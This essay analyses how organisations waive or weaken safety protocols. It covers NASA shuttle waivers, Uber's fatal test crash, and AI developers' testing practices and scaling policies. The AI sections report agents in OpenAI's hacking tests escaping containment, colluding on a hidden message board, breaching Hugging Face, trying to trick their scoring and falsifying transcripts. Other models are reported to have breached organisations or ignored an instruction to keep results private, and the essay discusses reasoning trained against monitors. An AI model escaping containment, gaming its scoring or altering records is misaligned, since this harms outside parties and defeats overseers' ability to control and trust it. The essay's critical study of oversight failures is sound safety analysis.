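Meanwhile, NASA had accumulated safety waivers. According to *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, Florida Today reported that Columbia had launched with twice as many waivers for flaws in critical systems as Challenger. It gave the number 1,672 without making clear which shuttle this referred to, so Columbia had at least that many. An organisation that records every known flaw will have more waivers than one that records few, so a high count doesn't prove carelessness. But nobody can keep that many accepted dangers in mind. After the accident NASA cleared out waivers, some of them out of date, and Wayne Hale, the programme's deputy manager, said that those remaining would keep managers' attention on real problems. Expiry dates would have forced NASA to clear out some of the waivers earlier.

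The board also recommended taking the decision away from the people running the flights and giving an independent engineering authority responsibility for all technical requirements and waivers. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose every flight has the same chance of ending in disaster, and the outcomes are independent. If that chance is r, the probability of n flights in a row without a loss is (1 − r)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of r at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

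Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 24 flights without a loss, the 95% upper bound on the loss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 12%. The record alone therefore could not rule out a loss about once every nine flights. If the true loss rate were 4%, there would still be about a 38% chance of 24 flights without a loss. For long runs without a loss, dividing 3 by the number of flights gives nearly the same bound.

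| Clean runs in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 87 | 3.4% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The space shuttle flew 87 times between its two accidents, but that record was still compatible with losing a shuttle about once every 30 flights. To support a claim that the risk was below 1 in 1,000, NASA would have needed about 3,000 flights without a loss, which would have taken more than 300 years at the 1985 rate of nine a year.

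The bound is not an estimate of the risk, so a team with other good evidence of safety may reasonably believe that the true rate is much lower. But that belief then rests mostly on the other evidence. Someone who thought before the first flight that loss rates of 1 in 25 and 1 in 1,000 were equally likely should have become only about 72% confident in the lower rate after the 24 clean flights, up from 50%.

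The first row of the table covers an AI developer that has released ten models without a certain test and has seen no serious harm. In the earlier example, skipping a two-week test made sense only if the test's chance of preventing an accident was below 1 in 4,000. To establish this from a clean record alone, the developer would need about 12,000 accident-free releases without the test.

### When a long record does count

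A sufficiently long record can be strong evidence. By 2003, the US Navy's nuclear-powered ships had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The same formula gives an upper bound of about 1 accident in 1,800 reactor-years. That bound is somewhat too low, because ships that share a design and a training programme are not independent trials, but the record is still far more informative than 24 flights.

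The Navy built its safety record while following its rules, so a team cannot use a record like this to justify dropping the practices that may have produced it. The Columbia board found few waivers and little tailoring of requirements in SUBSAFE, the Navy programme that protects submarines against flooding. Project managers needed approval from both the technical authority and a separate compliance organisation to adapt a requirement. The Navy's reactor programme encouraged staff to report bad news and dissenting views, and it had taught more than 5,000 people about the Challenger accident.

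A record of success is good evidence only for conditions similar to those in which it was built. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F at launch, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. Twenty of the earlier flights had taken place above 63°F and provided little evidence of how the rubber in the joints would behave in the cold. The other four had succeeded at 63°F or below, but four successes are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 53% at 95% confidence. AI developers face the same problem with each new model, because the abilities that make it worth releasing are also a reason to doubt that its predecessors' record applies to it.

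Near misses can provide information much sooner than disasters. NASA recovered most of its boosters from the sea, so engineers could examine the O-rings, and they found damage to field joints on 7 of the 24 flights. If one in ten flights with such damage had ended in a serious leak, NASA would have lost a shuttle on about 3% of flights. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but engineers could investigate the real rate, whereas counting safe landings would have taken decades to reveal a risk of that size.

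People can also treat a near miss as evidence of safety. Mulloy pointed out that the worst erosion in a field joint was 0.053 inches, while later tests showed that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, which looked like a safety factor of more than two. That reasoning works if engineers know what causes the damage and what limits it, but the nozzle ring that lost 0.171 inches showed that they did not. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, compared the decisions to "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each flight that survives becomes a reason to lower the standard a little for the next.

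### Anthropic's repeated training error

A record can also look clean because nobody has found the fault. Anthropic's models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people or monitoring software can check it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. This works best if the reasoning doesn't affect the reward, the score that training teaches a model to increase. Otherwise the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well but conceals what it is doing.

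Anthropic mistakenly exposed its models' reasoning to the reward signal more than once, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. One technical fault affected fewer than 0.01% of samples in the training of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's discovery of this fault did not stop a separate one from affecting about 8% of training episodes for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The second fault had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, where it had gone unnoticed. An earlier model, Opus 4, had its reasoning exposed too, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether staff should avoid this.

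The two technical faults were errors in execution. Anthropic did not decide to skip a safeguard, whereas NASA managers signed waivers knowing about the damage. The cases are similar in what happened after the first warning. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process once it found the small fault, and guesses that a reasonably reliable check would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. That is an outsider's estimate, and Redwood Research calls its account of the causes speculation.

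The known consequences are limited. Anthropic did not rely heavily on readable reasoning in its risk assessment, and Redwood Research doubts that these accidents are the main reason Anthropic's models seem to reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. Redwood also praises Anthropic for disclosing the accidents, which outsiders could not otherwise have criticised.

Redwood Research suggests that inspecting 100 random training samples would probably have caught the larger fault. If 8% of samples were faulty, the chance that all 100 would look clean is about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would almost certainly have missed the smaller fault, because if only 0.01% of samples were faulty, that chance is about 99%.

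## Running without safeguards during internal testing

Some tests work only if the team switches a safeguard off. Developers fit their public models with classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. If a classifier blocks every attempt to break into a computer, a test of hacking ability measures the classifier and shows little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed it. A safeguard can also interfere with the system being tested, as when two computers in one car both try to control the brakes.

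Leaving out a safeguard makes the test more accurate, but it also removes protection from anyone the test could reach. Whether this is justified therefore depends on containment that keeps harmful actions inside the test, and on supervision by people or software that can notice trouble and stop it. A team has to verify both before it starts, because a flaw in the containment may be discovered only after it has caused harm. The justification also covers only safeguards that would distort the measurement. A classifier that blocks hacking would ruin a hacking test, but an alarm that tells staff when a model contacts an outside computer would not change the score.

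AI developers face an extra difficulty because they run the test to learn how capable the model is, yet the containment has to be strong enough for whatever they find. It makes sense to design the containment for the most capable model they could plausibly have, and to begin with a small, closely watched run.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that companies routinely stress-test unreleased products, usually without harming outsiders. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that an AI model escaping a test was more like a new aircraft falling on people who weren't passengers.

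### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing with its own automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes several protections that Uber had removed or weakened before the crash.

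Volvo had equipped the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians. Uber had these systems switch off whenever its own system was driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The brake unit also could not resolve conflicting commands from the two systems.

Uber's own emergency braking was weaker. Its engineers worried that the car would brake violently for dangers that weren't there, so they programmed the system to hold off hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency. During that second, the system checked the danger or waited for the operator, the person in the driver's seat, to take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it braked hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed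 the car gradually, even though harder braking might have made the collision less severe.

In Tempe, the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and the delay took up one of those seconds. The car hit her at 39 mph.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of how she might have walked. The factory braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The car was also travelling slightly faster than the 43 mph that Volvo had designed the pedestrian function to handle. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course at the same speed as the original, and a standard Volvo either missed the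 dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. This is good evidence that the disabled braking would have prevented the crash or made it much less severe.

Uber relied on the operator to make up for these gaps. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. A new tablet simplified the note-taking, so Uber cut the crew to one, which let it run more cars. On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

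Uber can't defend switching off the brakes by pointing to the operator's conduct. People are very poor at watching for failures in an automated system, and they get worse as failures become rarer. This operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, although it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018.

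A second person would have helped even if neither was fully attentive. If two people each looked away from the road 34% of the time, independently, both would be looking away about 12% of the time. A colleague in the next seat might also have discouraged the operator from watching television.

Uber disabled the factory automatic braking because of radar interference, added the delay because of false alarms, and cut the crew because of its larger fleet. All three changes made safety depend more on one person staying alert. As at Macondo, nobody seems to have examined their combined effect. Uber's automated-driving division had no formal safety plan, safety department or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations handled safety alongside his own job and had no experience in safety management.

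Uber later solved the radar problem by moving its own radars to a different frequency and working with Volvo on which braking command should take priority. It returned to public roads nine months after the crash with the factory braking on, the one-second delay removed and two people in each car. A new camera system alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. Uber also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, and at that speed it saw no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. Before the crash, Uber could have kept its cars off public roads, or run them at low speeds with two people on board, until it had made these changes.

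### The early GPT-4 trial in India

Sometimes a company deliberately tests an unapproved system on the public. In June 2024, the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing containing an unreleased GPT-4 in India in 2022. He said that a safety board shared by Microsoft and OpenAI had not yet approved it. Microsoft at first denied using any OpenAI model in the trial. It later confirmed that it had run small tests with an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

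Microsoft could not justify this trial as contained, because members of the public were using the model. Keeping the trial small limited how many people a fault could affect, but it was no substitute for the board checking for faults first. The trial also stayed out of public view for well over a year, until a former employee revealed it.

### The safeguards missing from OpenAI's hacking tests

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find security weaknesses and use them to attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model was responsible for most of the attack.

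OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity classifiers to measure the most the models could do. This was a good reason, since the classifiers would have blocked the activity it was measuring. But the models also lacked other protections that OpenAI gives its customers, including standing instructions to stay within bounds and "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen.

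After the incident, OpenAI tested how much these protections would have helped. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of the earlier level when OpenAI used its standard instructions and coding software. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. These results may overstate how well the protections would have worked in July, because OpenAI already knew what behaviour to look for.

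The argument for omitting the classifiers doesn't extend easily to these other protections. A model can obey an instruction to attack only its assigned target and still show how well it attacks that target. The instruction might lower the score somewhat, but OpenAI could have measured the effect by running part of the test with the instruction and part without it. A reviewing model that alerted staff without blocking anything would have affected the score even less.

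OpenAI did have some monitoring. A security tool on the research network raised alarms before the attack. The company also had software that scanned models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but used it mainly on employees' everyday coding rather than on research tests. The models with the fewest safeguards therefore got less of this supervision than the models employees used for coding. OpenAI says the expanded version it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

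The test also encouraged misbehaviour. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and its creators have said that some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow, and agents were more likely to look for a way around the task the longer they worked. Removing the unsolved tasks would have reduced the pressure to cheat, but it would also have made the test somewhat less accurate, because some of them may be solvable.

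### Warnings before the breach

Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times report carried by DT Next. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

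The Times saw the messages, so the account doesn't depend only on what the employees remembered after the attack. Outsiders can't judge how specific the warnings were without the full text. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but his published reply does not address the emails. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI is contesting the suit.

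If the report is correct, OpenAI's two reasons conflict. It removed safeguards to get an accurate measurement, which made supervision more important, but then declined to improve supervision because that would take time.

OpenAI's own report describes further warnings from inside the research environment:

| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitoring found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders of incident response still did not recognise the board's significance |
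| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which staff linked to ExploitGym | OpenAI stopped the test and found evidence the next day that its agents had attacked Hugging Face |

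On 27 June, the responders correctly identified the source of the alarm, which may have reassured them. In a hacking test, signs of an attack can look like the test working as planned. A team running such a test needs to decide beforehand which systems the model may attack and who must stop the run if it attacks anything else. A fair judgment of the responders would also require knowing how many similar alarms had turned out to be harmless.

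OpenAI's response to the discovery on 5 July is harder to excuse. By then it knew that agents had taken over a service meant to help contain them. It fixed the weaknesses it had found, but its account of the repairs doesn't mention a new test of the containment as a whole. Agents reached the public internet again early on 8 July, the day after testing resumed. Anthropic had made a similar mistake when it corrected one fault in its training process and missed another.

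The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July and took private code and credentials. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI realised that its models were involved on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and disclosed this the following day (OpenAI, 2026).

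Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI had responded more firmly to another model that year. That model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them publicly, according to Transformer. OpenAI took it out of internal use, recorded its misbehaviour and brought it back only after improving the safeguards. OpenAI apparently waited at least ten weeks to tell the public.

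### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the attack. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI and wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for test answers online, whereas METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. The difference matters to supervisors because a monitor that watches only for stolen answers could miss attempts to tamper with the scoring.

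The investigation produced much less evidence about OpenAI's decisions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the records it reviewed were from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned improvements. The public therefore has independent evidence of what the agents did, but relies on OpenAI and a few anonymous employees to learn what the company knew beforehand.

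OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR acknowledges that some of its judgement calls were influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its findings. There was also so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable".

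METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different copies of the records. In either case, supervisors need at least one record that the model under test cannot alter.

### Whether OpenAI's framework required more

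Soon after the attack, critics asked whether OpenAI had broken its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*, quotes two of them, Nathan Calvin of Encode and Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project. Both thought the models appeared to meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnson accepted that the wording was open to dispute, because the threshold mentions security flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones used in the attack might not qualify. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold.

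The critics have a stronger argument about the lower threshold, High, which OpenAI had already applied to GPT-5.6. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about the same threshold. OpenAI said then that High models needed the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use only if they could also act autonomously for long periods. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for days without human direction, so they seem to qualify even under OpenAI's narrower reading. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, which would weaken a reply that it learned of this ability only from the attack.

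According to METR, the ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents across several models. OpenAI could still argue that a test is not a large-scale deployment, since only a few employees used the research model. But the safeguards exist in case a model acts against its developer's wishes, so the number of agents and what they can reach seem more relevant than the number of employees who start them.

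### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI disabled ExploitGym and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that the models had been "operating under reduced safeguards". The company still runs some tests without classifiers, but it has restricted network access and added separate layers of isolation to reduce the chance that a single mistake defeats several checks and opens a way out.

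OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing. Under the new procedure, severe alerts summon staff at any hour. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, the on-call staff had let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new procedure puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. Some of the other changes, including automatic shutdown when nobody answers an alert, were still plans when OpenAI published its report in August.

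CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI saw the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security. The company therefore also plans to train its models more thoroughly to respect limits. That would add protection, but a team testing a new model would still need strong containment because it can't yet know how well the training has worked.

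In September, OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got through the new safeguards and reached the internet. DT Next reports that a review then found other cases of unauthorised access that nobody had noticed at the time. OpenAI responded much more cautiously than it had in early July, pausing training of its most advanced models and later deciding not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

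On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests it had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents dated back to April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. According to DT Next, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models escaped tests and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge.

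Anthropic appears to have exposed real organisations to the tests through an unnoticed error. A written containment plan would not have helped if the actual setup differed from it. If the error left an internet connection open, staff could have found it before the test by trying to reach an outside computer from inside the test environment. The same check would probably have found no problem at OpenAI, which had already blocked direct access. To find the indirect routes, OpenAI would have needed skilled testers to spend time trying to break out before it ran the models.

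## Weakening a protocol because competitors do not follow one

A developer may accept that a safety step applies to its model and does some good but see no point in taking it alone. If rivals release similar models without the step, much of the danger exists anyway, and the developer may lose customers, investors and staff to them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) warns that if one developer paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the industry's pace, and careful developers could no longer do safety research.

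Competition affects every model a company builds, so OpenAI and Anthropic have both addressed it in their protocols instead of waiving steps for one model at a time.

### Why each firm is tempted to drop its protocol

Suppose two firms, A and B, each decide whether to keep or drop a safety protocol. The numbers show how well each firm does, with Firm A's result first.

| | Firm B keeps | Firm B drops |
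|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Firm A drops | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its protocol, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping it. If B drops its protocol, A gets 1 by keeping its own and 2 by dropping it. A therefore gets 1 more by dropping its protocol whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both firms drop their protocols and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept them.

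A penalty larger than 1 for dropping the protocol changes the result. With a penalty of 1.5, a firm that drops its protocol gets 2.5 instead of 4, or 0.5 instead of 2, so keeping it is better in both cases. The penalty could be a fine, or the loss of customers who no longer trust the firm or of employees who joined because of its promises.

The example also assumes that the firms choose only once. Suppose instead they choose every year, and each will permanently drop its protocol once the other does. A firm that drops first gains 1 that year and loses 1 in every later year. Keeping the protocol is worthwhile if each year matters to the firm at least half as much as the year before. This works only if each firm can see whether the other has dropped its protocol, and it fails if one of them expects to win the race within a year.

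One firm's choice can also influence the other's. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a research blog post from the AI governance organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first. These frameworks then became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A developer may therefore gain more from setting an example than the table suggests.

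The most important omission is the harm an accident would do to the public, since the numbers measure only what is good for the firms. The example can therefore explain why a firm would drop its protocol, but it can't justify the decision.

### When a rival's carelessness makes a safeguard pointless

A safeguard's usefulness after a rival drops it depends on the type of danger. If the rival's model gives anyone the same help with making a weapon, an attacker blocked by one company can use the rival's model instead. The first company's safeguard then prevents little harm, unless that company's model is more capable or easier to use.

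Accidents are different because a firm's precautions still reduce the risk when its competitors take none. Suppose that in a given year a model with good containment has a 0.5% chance of escaping and causing a disaster, and a model without it has a 2% chance. If two firms each have one model and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1.0% if both contain their models, 2.5% if one does and 4.0% if neither does. The second firm to drop its containment adds almost exactly as much risk as the first. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's tests, and better monitoring of those tests could have stopped them, no matter how carelessly other companies ran their tests.

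How much a safeguard slows a company down also matters. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring needs roughly 20% more computing power and that the company has made it mandatory for its most capable training runs. On the same computers, a run that would have taken 100 days might take 120. That is a considerable disadvantage, but a much smaller one than stopping altogether. A company therefore can't justify omitting monitoring by describing what it would lose from a pause.

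### OpenAI's adjustment clause

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

Under the framework, OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It may then lower the safeguards it requires in that capability area, but only if it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

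These conditions are fairly demanding. If OpenAI can't find out what a rival is doing, its own requirements stay in place, and the public acknowledgement gives outsiders a chance to object. The condition about overall risk would also rule out most cuts to containment, since a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own accidents less likely. But OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions, and it doesn't define a "meaningful" increase. The clause had drawn criticism by the day after the announcement (Fortune, 2025).

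A company could keep the promise to remain more protective than its rival and still weaken its safeguards a great deal. Suppose three companies have safeguards that score 8 out of 10, and one of them cuts its score to 3. If the other two have clauses like OpenAI's, they could cut theirs to 4, and then to 2 if the first company fell to 1. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but it might not if each company judged every small reduction separately, as NASA did with the damage to its O-rings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several of the 12 companies it studied measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

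OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. A careless rival could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards without a formal adjustment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, though it may summarise or redact it.

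### Anthropic's changes before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic weakened two parts of its policy in spring 2025. It did not cite competition for either change, but both show how a company can revise a promise shortly before having to keep it.

Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with higher numbers meaning stricter protection. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped the general promise to define the tests for the next level in advance, saying that dangerous capabilities don't naturally come in discrete levels and that the promise added needless complexity.

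On 14 May Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders of any kind. Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons advice came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak that worked on every topic was more likely than theft to cause this. It also argued that employees added little to the risk because few of them would be able to steal the model.

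This is a reasonable argument about which attack is more likely, but it gives too little weight to how long the damage would last. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak after learning of it. If even one employee stole the model's files and published them, anyone could use the model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not recall the copies.

Eight days after the security change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it had placed under ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not kept its 2023 promise about ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and denied that Anthropic could change its policy at any time, since the board must approve revisions. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. It had also promised specific tests to warn that a model was approaching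 those thresholds, but the tests were missing.

The word "quietly" in the headline is only partly fair. Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy linked from its website, but the main list of revisions there did not clearly mention it. Most people who remembered the original promise would not have known to look for the change.

### Version 3.0: what Anthropic dropped, kept and added

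The largest revision, Version 3.0, came on 24 February 2026, and this time Anthropic gave competition as a main reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and Version 3.0 removed that commitment.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
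|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, with an exception if rivals lacked similar ones | A promise to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by governments | Planned for a later level but never clearly defined | A recommendation for the whole industry |
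| Models able to do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic would explain how it had made the risks acceptable | No such promise at this level |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Regular Risk Reports on overall danger, and a Roadmap of safety goals |

The old promise to pause always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the earlier versions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor bringing the world close to catastrophe. In 2024 it widened this to cover any developer that had passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic would also press the US government to act. Under Version 3.0, Anthropic starts with weaker promises and will do more if its rivals are careful or far behind, whereas before it would start with strong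 safeguards and might lower them if rivals were careless.

Anthropic's two promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which could automate research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard at a similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

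In the two-firm example, a firm that promises to keep its protocol as long as its rival does gives up the chance to get 4. If both firms made that promise and could check on each other, both could keep their protocols and get 3. But Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know whether its promises apply, and one careless competitor is enough to free it from matching the others. When Anthropic is uncertain about its rivals, its policy therefore lets it go ahead, whereas OpenAI's clause keeps the safeguards in place under the same uncertainty.

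### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023. In his view the old policy had design faults, including its effect on Anthropic's judgement. He doesn't claim that today's models made the change necessary. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop development alone, which would badly harm the company and bring the public little benefit. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

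This is a serious problem, because a developer that convinces itself a danger doesn't exist won't prepare for it. But any rule that demands a lot of a developer creates pressure to deny that it applies. Anthropic could have kept the requirements and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. That would have been difficult, since few organisations have the necessary expertise and independence, but it would have dealt with the pressure more directly.

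Later events give Karnofsky some support. In November 2026, about nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic declared in the stock-market filing Zinner describes that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It might have been slower to say so if doing so had required it to pause. The evidence is weak, though, because its models had also improved a great deal by then and companies have legal reasons to tell investors about risks.

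Karnofsky also thinks a pause by one company would probably fail as a warning. A developer can go a long time without being able to show whether a risk is low or high. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that its model would help people make weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the danger was high. He expects that if Anthropic had paused during that time, others would have thought it alarmist and rivals would have found it easier to raise money and hire staff.

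Karnofsky rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the industry because he thinks some companies close to the frontier would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity. If a company would rather have everyone drop their protocols than have everyone keep them, an offer to cooperate won't persuade it to keep its own. He doesn't name these companies, so outsiders can't check this claim.

His best evidence comes from the old policy, which he credits with making Anthropic much better at resisting jailbreaks on weapons topics because many departments had to work towards one public goal. By contrast, he saw no plausible way to protect models against well-resourced governments within about two years without something close to a pause, and staff did not know how to begin working towards that goal. This is a good argument for adding achievable goals such as those in the Roadmap, but a less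 convincing one for removing the limit on what Anthropic may build if it misses them.

### The critics and GovAI's mixed verdict

Critics say that Anthropic let people believe its commitment was binding. Some report that employees repeatedly told them it was, and others say that people made career decisions because of the promise to pause. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression, but he has seen few specific examples of people who relied on it. Anthropic did not hide the exception for careless rivals, which was in the published text all along. But a company that benefits when people think its promise is firm has a duty to correct them if it isn't.

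Williams and Freund began with a negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They consider three options that Anthropic had: keeping the promise and pausing when necessary, keeping the promise and using the exception, or dropping the promise and explaining why. They prefer the last. Using the exception would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. They also value the Risk Reports, particularly because these cover some models that only employees can use.

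Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Anthropic could acknowledge high risk in a report while defending the release, which would attract less attention than a pause or an obvious broken promise. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the additional reporting. In their view, Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for releasing very capable models. These measures would be a small burden, so competition is a poor excuse for leaving them out. They add that if Anthropic believes only collective action can keep the risk low, it should campaign harder for regulation.

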